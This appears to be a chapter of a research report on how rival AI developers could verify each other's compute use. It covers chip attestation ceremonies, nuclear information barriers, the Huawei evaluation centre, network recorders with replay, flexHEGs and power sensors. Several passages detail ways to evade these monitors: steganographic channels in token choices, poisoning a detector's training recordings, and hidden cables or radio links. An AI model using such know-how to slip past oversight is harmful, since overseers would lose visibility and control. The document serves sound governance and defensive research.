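B would accept a report only if both B and the manufacturer had signed the chip's certificate. A corrupt employee of the manufacturer could not forge a valid certificate, because the employee could not produce B's signature. If many developers took part, a public institute in each country could sign on their behalf, but each developer would have to trust its country's institute.

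ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, has held similar ceremonies since 2010 for the key that secures the domain name system. At least three of seven volunteers from different countries must be present to unlock the equipment, and the public can watch a recording. ICANN's participants all want the key to be secure, whereas A might want to steal this one. B should therefore bring its own measuring equipment and expect A to do the same.

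The random-number generator also matters after the ceremony if every signature needs a new secret number. The designers can avoid relying on it by using a standard method in which the chip calculates that number from its key and the message. But B still needs the microscope inspection to show that the chip uses this method.

A and B also need a rule for stolen keys. Baker and colleagues consider it necessary to be able to revoke a chip's key, so that a theft does not cause permanent damage. If revocation needed both signatures, A could keep a stolen key in use by refusing to sign. But if B could revoke a key alone, it could stop A from proving that it had kept its promise. One solution is to let either side revoke a chip, and to certify sealed spares at the same ceremony so that A can replace a revoked chip within a day.

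A could still attack the chip later in its own laboratory, and would know from the published design exactly where the chip stores its key. The chip would need either a tamper-evident enclosure and regular inspections, as a server on A's premises would, or a casing that erases the key when opened.

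## What have rivals achieved by auditing equipment together?

AI developers have never built or inspected a chip together, but governments have tried similar projects. For decades, nuclear powers have tried to build instruments that both sides could trust when one inspects the other's warheads. In Britain, Huawei owned a centre, overseen by the government, that spent more than ten years examining the company's equipment in the country's telecoms networks.

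### A device that shows only pass or fail

Suppose country A has promised to dismantle some warheads, and country B sends inspectors to confirm that the objects A presents are real warheads. The inspectors could confirm this by measuring radiation from the plutonium, but a full measurement would also show them how A builds its weapons. Engineers therefore developed the information barrier, a device that measures the object, analyses the data inside a closed box and shows only a red or green light.

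A fears that the box will leak A's secrets, and B fears that the light will turn green whatever A puts in front of it. The two developers in an AI safety test have the same worries about a TEE. Each side wants to be the last to open the box, because whoever has it last could alter it. A has the advantage because the warhead is in its building. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), the physicist Alexander Glaser says that a country that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings can design "a machine that always gives you a green light".

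Some barriers check properties that both sides have agreed on, such as whether an object contains more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. Others compare an object's radiation with a template, a recording from a warhead that the inspectors trust because, for example, they picked it at random from a missile. Kütt and Glaser (2019) explain in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that templates allow simpler detectors and measurements that take minutes instead of hours. However, the template is secret, and somebody has to store it.

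### The American and Russian devices

In August 2001, US experts demonstrated an information barrier to a Russian delegation, using a classified plutonium object. MacArthur (1999) had set two aims in *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier for the Mayak/PPIA Demonstration*: to show that the device revealed nothing classified, and to convince the Russians that an inspector could fully check how it worked. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the Russians chose a sample for a repeat measurement and examined the equipment up close. But the device contained five computers running DOS and Windows, and an inspector cannot find a hidden switch in such a system just by looking at it.

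Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov later built a barrier called AVNG under a contract with US laboratories. The two countries wrote the specifications together and met many times to review the design. AVNG checked whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons material.

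*AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes how the design let inspectors test the device without seeing secrets. In open mode, which worked only with unclassified objects, a monitor displayed the full measurements. In secure mode, only the lights worked. A dishonest host might build a device that measured correctly in open mode and cheated in secure mode. The engineers therefore used two computers, one to measure and one to control the mode, and data could pass only from the first to the second. The measuring computer had no information about the mode, so it had to treat every object the same way.

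The demonstration took place at Sarov over three days in June 2009. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) reports that the lights were correct for every plutonium sample and for an imitation made from other radioactive materials. AVNG also shut itself down when the operators opened a door, cut the power or pressed the emergency stop.

However, the US observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, where they followed events by telephone and watched the video each afternoon. To check that the video was new, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the recording. They also asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera. These checks served the same purpose as the random number that B sends before an attestation report. They showed when the recording was made but,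 like the random number, not what was inside the machine.

The Americans' best evidence came from the plutonium samples, whose properties they already knew, and from their years of involvement in the design. However, Russia had made the samples, and the measurements that US experts checked came from another Russian institute. Together, this is reasonable evidence that AVNG could work as intended, but weaker evidence that the machine on the video had no hidden switch.

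### A barrier built by Britain and Norway

In 2007 the UK and Norway began developing a barrier together, the first such project between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. Their device was small, ran on batteries and used standard commercial parts. It measured the same plutonium ratio that AVNG did and compared it with an agreed threshold.

The team tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in autumn 2012, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, present. It then improved the analysis and tested the device again on standard samples in 2014. The team also wrote the software in both Ada, a high-level language, and assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions, to find out whether one version was easier to check. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) nevertheless described the device as a research tool that would be challenging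 to use in a real inspection.

In a 2010 exercise, Norwegians played the inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site, and the British hosts withheld the building plans and the design of the warhead containers. Without this information, the inspectors could not tell whether the hosts could fool a radiation detector, and they never worked out a suitable inspection plan. A Verifier with a perfect security chip would have the same problem if the Prover refused to explain how the rest of its data centre worked.

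### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser thought earlier barriers were too complicated, so they built one from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors.

The chip's age matters as much as its simplicity. In the 1970s nobody knew that inspectors would use the 6502 to check warheads, so it is hard to see how a manufacturer could have hidden a suitable backdoor in it.

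The device sorts gamma rays by energy into 12 ranges and compares the number in each range, M, with the number in the template, T:

χ² = (M₁ − T₁)²/T₁ + (M₂ − T₂)²/T₂ + … + (M₁₂ − T₁₂)²/T₁₂.

If the template has 10,000 gamma rays in one range and the device counts 10,500, that range adds 25 to the total score. Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100, though real inspectors and hosts would have to negotiate it. They measured a cobalt source 150 times, then added a weak caesium source and measured 150 more times. The scores clearly separated the two sets of measurements, and each measurement took two to three minutes.

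Kütt and Glaser used ordinary laboratory sources, not plutonium, and no rival tried to cheat. The 6502 is still in production, so a host could substitute a modern copy with a hidden circuit. They suggest checking the chips with X-rays or confirming their age. The original chip would be much easier to check than a modern one, because its features are about 8,000 nanometres wide. Both sides would also have to check the part that turns the detector's signal into numbers.

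By 2019, researchers had worked for about thirty years without producing a barrier that both hosts and inspectors would accept, and no treaty had used one to confirm a warhead. New START, a US-Russian treaty, used neutron detectors only to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Inspectors did not need a barrier for this because such an object has no warhead design to protect.

### Choosing devices at random

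Arms-control engineers have proposed random selection to solve the problem of which side inspects a device last. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) propose that the two sides design a device together and make several identical copies. The host checks all of them for information leaks. The inspectors then choose one copy at random for the measurement and take one or more others home, where they can dismantle them. The host keeps the copy that measures the warhead, so the inspectors take home only copies that have never been near one.

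Suppose the host presents ten copies, and the inspectors use one and dismantle four. If the host has altered one copy, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it. If it has altered two, the chance that they use one of them is 20%, but there is then a 4 in 9 chance that the other is among the four they dismantle. The host therefore gets away with it only

0.2 × 5/9 ≈ 0.11, or 11% of the time.

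With three altered copies, the figure falls to about 8%. These odds assume that the inspectors recognise an altered copy when they dismantle it. A cheating host also runs a large risk of getting caught, which may deter it more than the low chance of success.

*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, 2010) warns that the method does not solve every problem. The inspectors have to be sure that nobody alters the chosen device between selection and measurement, which is difficult when it sits in the host's building. They also have to guard the copies they take home until they have examined them. Building the device from small modules helps, because the inspectors can take home a few parts instead of a whole machine.

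### The Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, England, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned and paid for it. Its staff, 38 people at the end of 2018, needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services, and one recruit had to leave that year after failing the check.

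The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products mattered for national security. A board had overseen the Huawei evaluation centre since 2014, and by 2019 its chair was the head of the NCSC and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, accountants from Ernst & Young checked each year whether the evaluation centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters and found no major concerns.

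The centre had far more access to Huawei's products than any outsider has to the firmware of an Nvidia GPU. British security teams and Huawei's headquarters approved its new building, which could hold all of Huawei's source code and working copies of customers' networks. In 2018 the staff completed 39 product evaluations. They aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

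In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board was still satisfied that the centre's work sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In 2018, eight years after the centre opened, the board gave only "limited assurance". One reason, Commsrisk reported, was that the software in British networks might differ from what the centre had examined. The NCSC wanted Huawei to make its builds repeatable, so that the centre could produce the runnable files from the source code and compare them with the installed ones. ITPro's *UK gov* quotes the board as saying that Huawei had not yet made the necessary changes part of its wider development process. The centre's engineers therefore still could not routinely show that British networks were running the code they had read.

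Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* says the board also found that Huawei had too little control over software from other companies. In 2019 the board saw no material progress on the problems it had reported the year before. Its *Annual Report 2021* describes some progress during 2020 in matching the installed software to the source code, but no overall improvement in quality. These findings concern careless engineering, not deliberate backdoors.

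The centre was good at finding problems. All the board's members, including the Huawei executive, approved the 2019 and 2021 reports, so both sides accepted some very critical findings. But the centre could not make Huawei fix its software.

In July 2020 the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year. It also told them to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new US sanctions, which cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology and made its future products harder to assess. The government issued formal orders to the operators in 2022, under a law passed the year before.

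### How much of this would work for AI chips?

Random selection would be easier with AI chips than with warhead instruments. Manufacturers already make thousands of identical GPUs, so B could choose from A's next delivery instead of paying for special copies. B could take some of the chips home before any of them held A's weights. However, a GPU in A's data centre would need guarding for years, while a warhead instrument needs guarding only until the measurement is over. B might also dismantle an altered chip without noticing the alteration, as the microscope tests showed.

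Simplicity is harder to achieve with AI chips. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, nearly 19 million times as many as a 6502, and Nvidia designed it when the US and China were already in dispute over chips. A processor as old as the 6502 could not replace it. The Apple IIe's processor runs at about a million cycles per second, so even at one byte per cycle, it would need more than 11 days just to read a terabyte of weights. At best, such a processor could do a small job in a separate monitoring device.

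The warhead projects also took longer than AI chips stay current. AVNG's requirements dated from 2001, and its demonstration took place in 2009. Britain and Norway still had only a research tool after eight years. Nvidia releases a new GPU generation every year or two, so an eight-year audit would approve a chip that A had already replaced.

Firmware changes even faster. If a vendor released new firmware every month and auditors examined it every two years, as the Huawei centre aimed to do with products, they would see one version in 24. They could save time by reading only the lines that had changed since the last version, but this works only if the builds are repeatable, and CENSUS managed to rebuild only part of Intel's firmware. A and B should therefore insist on repeatable builds before anyone starts reading code. For an urgent security fix, A and B could accept the new version at once,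 audit it afterwards and, if they found a problem, repeat any test that had relied on it.

Chip vendors would also need a reason to show their code to a rival country's experts. Huawei had one because it wanted to keep selling to British operators. Britain had no manufacturer of Huawei's size that would have profited from seeing the code. Nvidia sells almost nothing to Chinese data centres, so China can offer it little in return, and it competes directly with Huawei. Auditors might keep any flaws they found for their own government's spies. Huawei accepted this risk when it opened its code to a centre that reported to part of GCHQ, but Nvidia would need permission from the US government, which might not accept the risk.

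MacArthur, Hauck and Thron assume both sides want their agreement to succeed. If A and B take turns as Prover and Verifier, each has some reason to treat the other fairly. But Britain and Huawei were both still taking part in their arrangement when sanctions from a third country undermined it. An American and a Chinese developer could lose theirs in the same way if the US government stopped exports of the chip they had spent years auditing.

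## Can the checking be moved from the AI chip to simpler shared devices?

Auditing an AI chip takes years, largely because the chip is complex and its design is secret. A and B could instead record what goes into and out of A's data centre. The recorder can use much slower and simpler chips than a GPU. Baker and colleagues argue that when one chip both runs the AI and checks it, improving security may require delaying or replacing the whole chip. Engineers can design an off-chip device purely for security and add it to GPUs that A already owns.

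TEEs and zero-knowledge proofs also miss any computation that A does not submit for checking, whereas a recorder on every cable out of the building would capture every answer that leaves it.

### Recording the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a recorder on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes the checks that would follow. It is a working draft by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit.

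Suppose A has promised that its public service will use only the weights behind c, the commitment from the safety test. A customer's question would then go through these steps:

1. The question arrives encrypted. A's gateway decrypts it and passes it through the recorder to the GPUs, and the answer leaves by the same route.
2. The recorder hashes the traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to B.
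3. A keeps the traffic itself, or the means to reproduce it exactly. It also keeps a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which answer and which model and settings produced it.
4. Later, B picks some hashes at random. A has to deliver the matching data to a replay cluster, a small group of computers that both sides guard.
5. The cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, runs the declared model on the question and compares the result with the recorded answer.

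If A secretly used another model, the replay will normally produce a different answer. If A cannot supply data that match a hash, it has failed the check. A replay mismatch is less conclusive, because a hardware fault or a software bug could also cause it. Cankaya therefore wants A and B to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. Otherwise, a cheat could blame every one on a malfunction.

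As with proofs, B can check a random sample of answers. If A used another model for one answer in 1,000, then 3,200 checks would expose this about 96% of the time. If A did so for one answer in a million, B would need about 3 million checks for a similar chance of detection. That could be feasible for an automated system, which Cankaya expects to check millions of workloads a day.

### Doing without a jointly trusted chip

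A might fear that the recorder will send B more than hashes. B might fear that A will hide messages in its traffic, such as the results of a forbidden computation. Cankaya and colleagues let each side supply its own chips and let the other side check them.

The hashes travel to B through an optical fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives A a copy of the same light. A calculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that B received only these. B's chip could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the light, so a device belonging to A receives the signal and retransmits it. Another splitter returns a copy of the retransmitted signal to B's chip, so B can detect any change that A's device made to the hashes.

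A could hide messages in the parts of a network packet that a computer may fill with arbitrary numbers. The recorder overwrites these with random numbers, but whoever chose the random numbers could also use them as a code. The recorder therefore combines a number from each side, as in the key ceremony, so that neither side controls the result. Both sides commit to their numbers before revealing them. If A's number is 1011 and B's is 0110, the result is 1101, with a 1 wherever the two numbers differ.

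A and B then have to agree only on simple optical parts, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. Nobody has to prove that a finished chip matches its published design. If the two sides' chips disagree, somebody still has to find out which one is wrong. Cankaya lists a secure alarm for this case as an open problem.

The recorder cannot clean the answers themselves. As with chips from two countries, a replay has to tolerate small rounding differences, and A's software could exploit this by choosing between nearly tied tokens to spell out a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could leave this way. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to

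200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in under three days. By comparison, faking hardware failures would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

The estimate is a worst case in which A controls every answer. Software that always gives identical results on the same hardware would largely close the gap, because the replay would no longer need a tolerance. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published such software in 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed.

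An exact replay generally requires the same type of GPU that A uses, which B may distrust. Cankaya proposes putting a simple computer that B trusts in charge of the GPU. This computer gives the GPU the question but withholds A's recorded answer, so a rigged GPU cannot copy it.

### Guarding the replay cluster

The replay cluster has to read A's weights and A's customers' questions. Baker and colleagues propose that B supply, secure and operate the computers, so that B can believe the verdict. A would control the exits, with guards checking every cable and searching people for storage devices as they leave. A might also have to enclose the room in a metal shield that blocks radio signals. A's staff would watch the operators and their screens. Someone could still bribe a guard, but A already takes that risk in its own data centres.

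Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together. B could bring secret tests there, such as its biology questions, and run them on A's weights. The data centre would replace C, the human go-between, so A and B would rely on guards from both sides instead of trusting C's staff.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a related design meant to protect models against the most capable states. The design uses strict internal partitions and one-way data links. A shared centre would need similar protection against outsiders, and would also have to protect each owner from the other.

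Cankaya would keep the replay cluster inside A's data centre, so that A's secrets never leave the building. The cluster would have at least three separate groups of computers, one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each group would replay the same sample, and no verdict would leave unless the groups agreed. Splitters would let A and B see everything that comes out.

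The verdict would be very short, and if the sample is clean, it might consist only of the hashes B had asked about. B's computers could still leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong result and blocking the verdict, so A and B would agree on a maximum number of faults. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. A single bit can answer a yes-or-no question about A's customers or training data.

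### Other places to put the checker

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments that the neutral data centre later checks. TEEs in existing AI chips could commit to the data and code they use, or network equipment could commit to all the traffic. A and B could also use both methods, so that a forged attestation report would not be enough and A would also have to get past the network equipment.

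Baker and colleagues treat chips, network recorders and sensors as three separate layers, each of which could eventually verify an agreement without the others. They add three that depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The network recorders could also sit between servers, or even between individual GPUs, where traffic reveals more about the computation than it does at the edge of the building.

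Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, put the checker beside the AI chip. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which can encrypt the chip's data and sign statements about its work. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the guarantee processor should withstand attacks that get through the enclosure.

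A recorder helps B find a violation afterwards, while a flexHEG could prevent one. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the guarantee processor could block a training run that exceeds an agreed size. Representatives of several parties would have to approve any change to the rules.

| Approach | What B can learn | What B still has to trust |
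|---|---|---|
| Attestation by the AI chip | Which code, model and data the chip used | The chip vendors, and the chip's resistance to tampering by A |
| FlexHEG | Whether the chip's work followed the agreed rules | The guarantee processor, its keys and the enclosure |
| Network recorder | Whether the traffic matches A's declarations | B's own chips, and the guards and inspectors who rule out other connections |
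| Power sensor | Roughly how much and what kind of work a chip did | The sensor's installation, and the recordings used for comparison |

FlexHEGs bring back several problems of attestation, because B would again rely on a signature from a processor that A can attack and whose manufacture B has to check. The guarantee processor would still be easier to secure than a GPU, because it can be smaller and its designers do not have to compete on speed.

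### What power sensors can detect

A network recorder gives B no direct evidence of what GPUs do between messages, but GPUs draw power whenever they compute. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a current probe to one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models. When they disguised training as inference, the software detected at least 99% of cases for three of the four disguises, all of which were also previously unseen.

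In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a detector only on permitted work and had it raise an alarm at anything else, so B would not have to predict how A might cheat. On a test day, it caught all 188 usable episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

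However, A could corrupt the recordings that the detector learns from. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of a set of 340 recordings would exceed it. When 18 recordings of training were added, they made up 5% of the enlarged set and pushed the threshold up to the level of training. The detector then missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. B would therefore need to witness the recording process and make sure that A was not training at the time.

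Kimpson used a single GPU and a model with only 168 million parameters, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) covers whole data centres but uses simulated power readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on hidden computing from a power reading. According to Kimpson, that limit becomes much tighter once the Verifier can rerun the declared work, so sensors would work best alongside a replay cluster.

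### How soon could this work?

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues wrote that focused work might produce and install off-chip devices in as little as several months, because the devices have narrow tasks and do not need the most advanced chip factories. Much of the technology already exists. Cankaya notes, for example, that the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Harack and colleagues expect a full system that can verify rules for data centres to take a few years of serious effort.

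Baker and colleagues concluded in the same month that off-chip checks would probably remain open to circumvention until research made substantial progress. They based this on the literature, 18 interviews with experts and a list of unsolved problems, rather than on attacks against a working device. One problem is how to confirm from the data passing between chips that a cluster ran only the declared work. Capturing all that data would also require redesigning equipment that is proprietary or comes in the same package as the AI chip. If A and B wanted a small margin of error, they might need a recorder or sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

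The two estimates partly measure different things. Harack and colleagues estimate how many months it would take to build the devices, while Baker and colleagues estimate when a determined state could no longer get around them. Scher and Thiergart also estimate development time, saying engineers could design and test one version of a flexHEG in under two years.

Evidence from 2026 supports the more cautious view of the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues had not yet built the hardware, and their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing much less than that. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at full speed, but its users have to trust whoever operates it.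 Cankaya hopes to keep the cost of the complete system below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

In the summer of 2026, the hardware engineering firm Amodo described a pilot it was building with network taps and replay on a rack of H200s, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The start-up Lucid Computing reports in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* that a progress review by Amodo rated tap installation, physical security and the security of the replay computers as not on track. Attempts to break the replay method had not begun.

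Lucid Computing is running a testbed of H100 servers on which a government-funded team attacks verification devices and publishes both failures and successes. Both companies work on this technology and benefit if others consider it urgent, so they have some reason to stress the gaps. Still, neither has reported a complete system that withstood a serious attack. A and B therefore could not rely on such a system today, though this does not refute Harack and colleagues, who assumed a focused effort.

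### Work that stays inside the data centre

A recorder at the edge of the building cannot detect a secret computation whose results stay inside. A could train a forbidden model there, ask it a few important questions and send out only short answers. Recording the links between GPUs would make this harder, but according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, it is not yet clear whether a splitter would leave enough light for these links to work.

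A simpler method is to put a recorder around each group of a few hundred GPUs. One group can run a model by itself, but a large training run would need many groups to exchange data through the recorders. A and B could also limit the speed of the cables between groups. Suppose a group has 128 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, and each token takes up 200 bytes with its packaging. The group then needs about 0.4 gigabits per second to send its answers. Training a model with a trillion parameters involves repeatedly exchanging updates of about two terabytes each, at two bytes per parameter. Each exchange would take about 11 hours over a cable limited to 0.4 gigabits per second.

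MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which speed limits separated training from inference, and notes that Amodo built a prototype limiter in 2026. The limits may become less effective as developers find ways to train with fewer or smaller exchanges. Harack and colleagues assume that training across several sites will eventually lose almost no efficiency.

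B could also send A random data to fill a server's memory, then request random pieces of it. A server can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching a piece from another machine takes one or two microseconds. Prompt answers would show that the data was filling the server's own memory, leaving no room for a secret model. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a whole group would take tens of minutes, but knows of no demonstration that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

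### Hidden connections and hostile devices

All these methods fail if A has a cable that B does not know about. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) says that network taps have to intercept all or almost all communication. A could also send signals by radio, through the power lines or through changes in heat. Cankaya's plan includes sensors that detect radio signals and sound, inspections of the cabling, and continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which equipment they touch. A would no longer have to give its secrets to a go-between, but it would have to accept B's inspectors in the building for as long as the agreement lasted.

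A would have its own worries about B's equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that A supervise the manufacture of the devices, scan them and take some of them apart. A should also keep them off the internet, which would make it harder for B to send a sabotage command to many devices at once. Traffic passes through the part of the recorder that cleans it, so a fault there could interrupt A's service. A flexHEG could do more damage, because it can disable the AI chip. Its designers want to keep the circuit that responds to tampering completely separate, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A rival could still try to get a harmful rule approved.

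### Undeclared sites

A might also train the forbidden model in an undeclared building, where B has no devices. Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips rather than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and several smaller sites can train a model together. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. This would work better for new chips than for those already sold.

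To find the rest, B would need satellite images, informants or intercepted messages. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. B is a private company without spies, so it would have to depend on what its government was willing to tell it.
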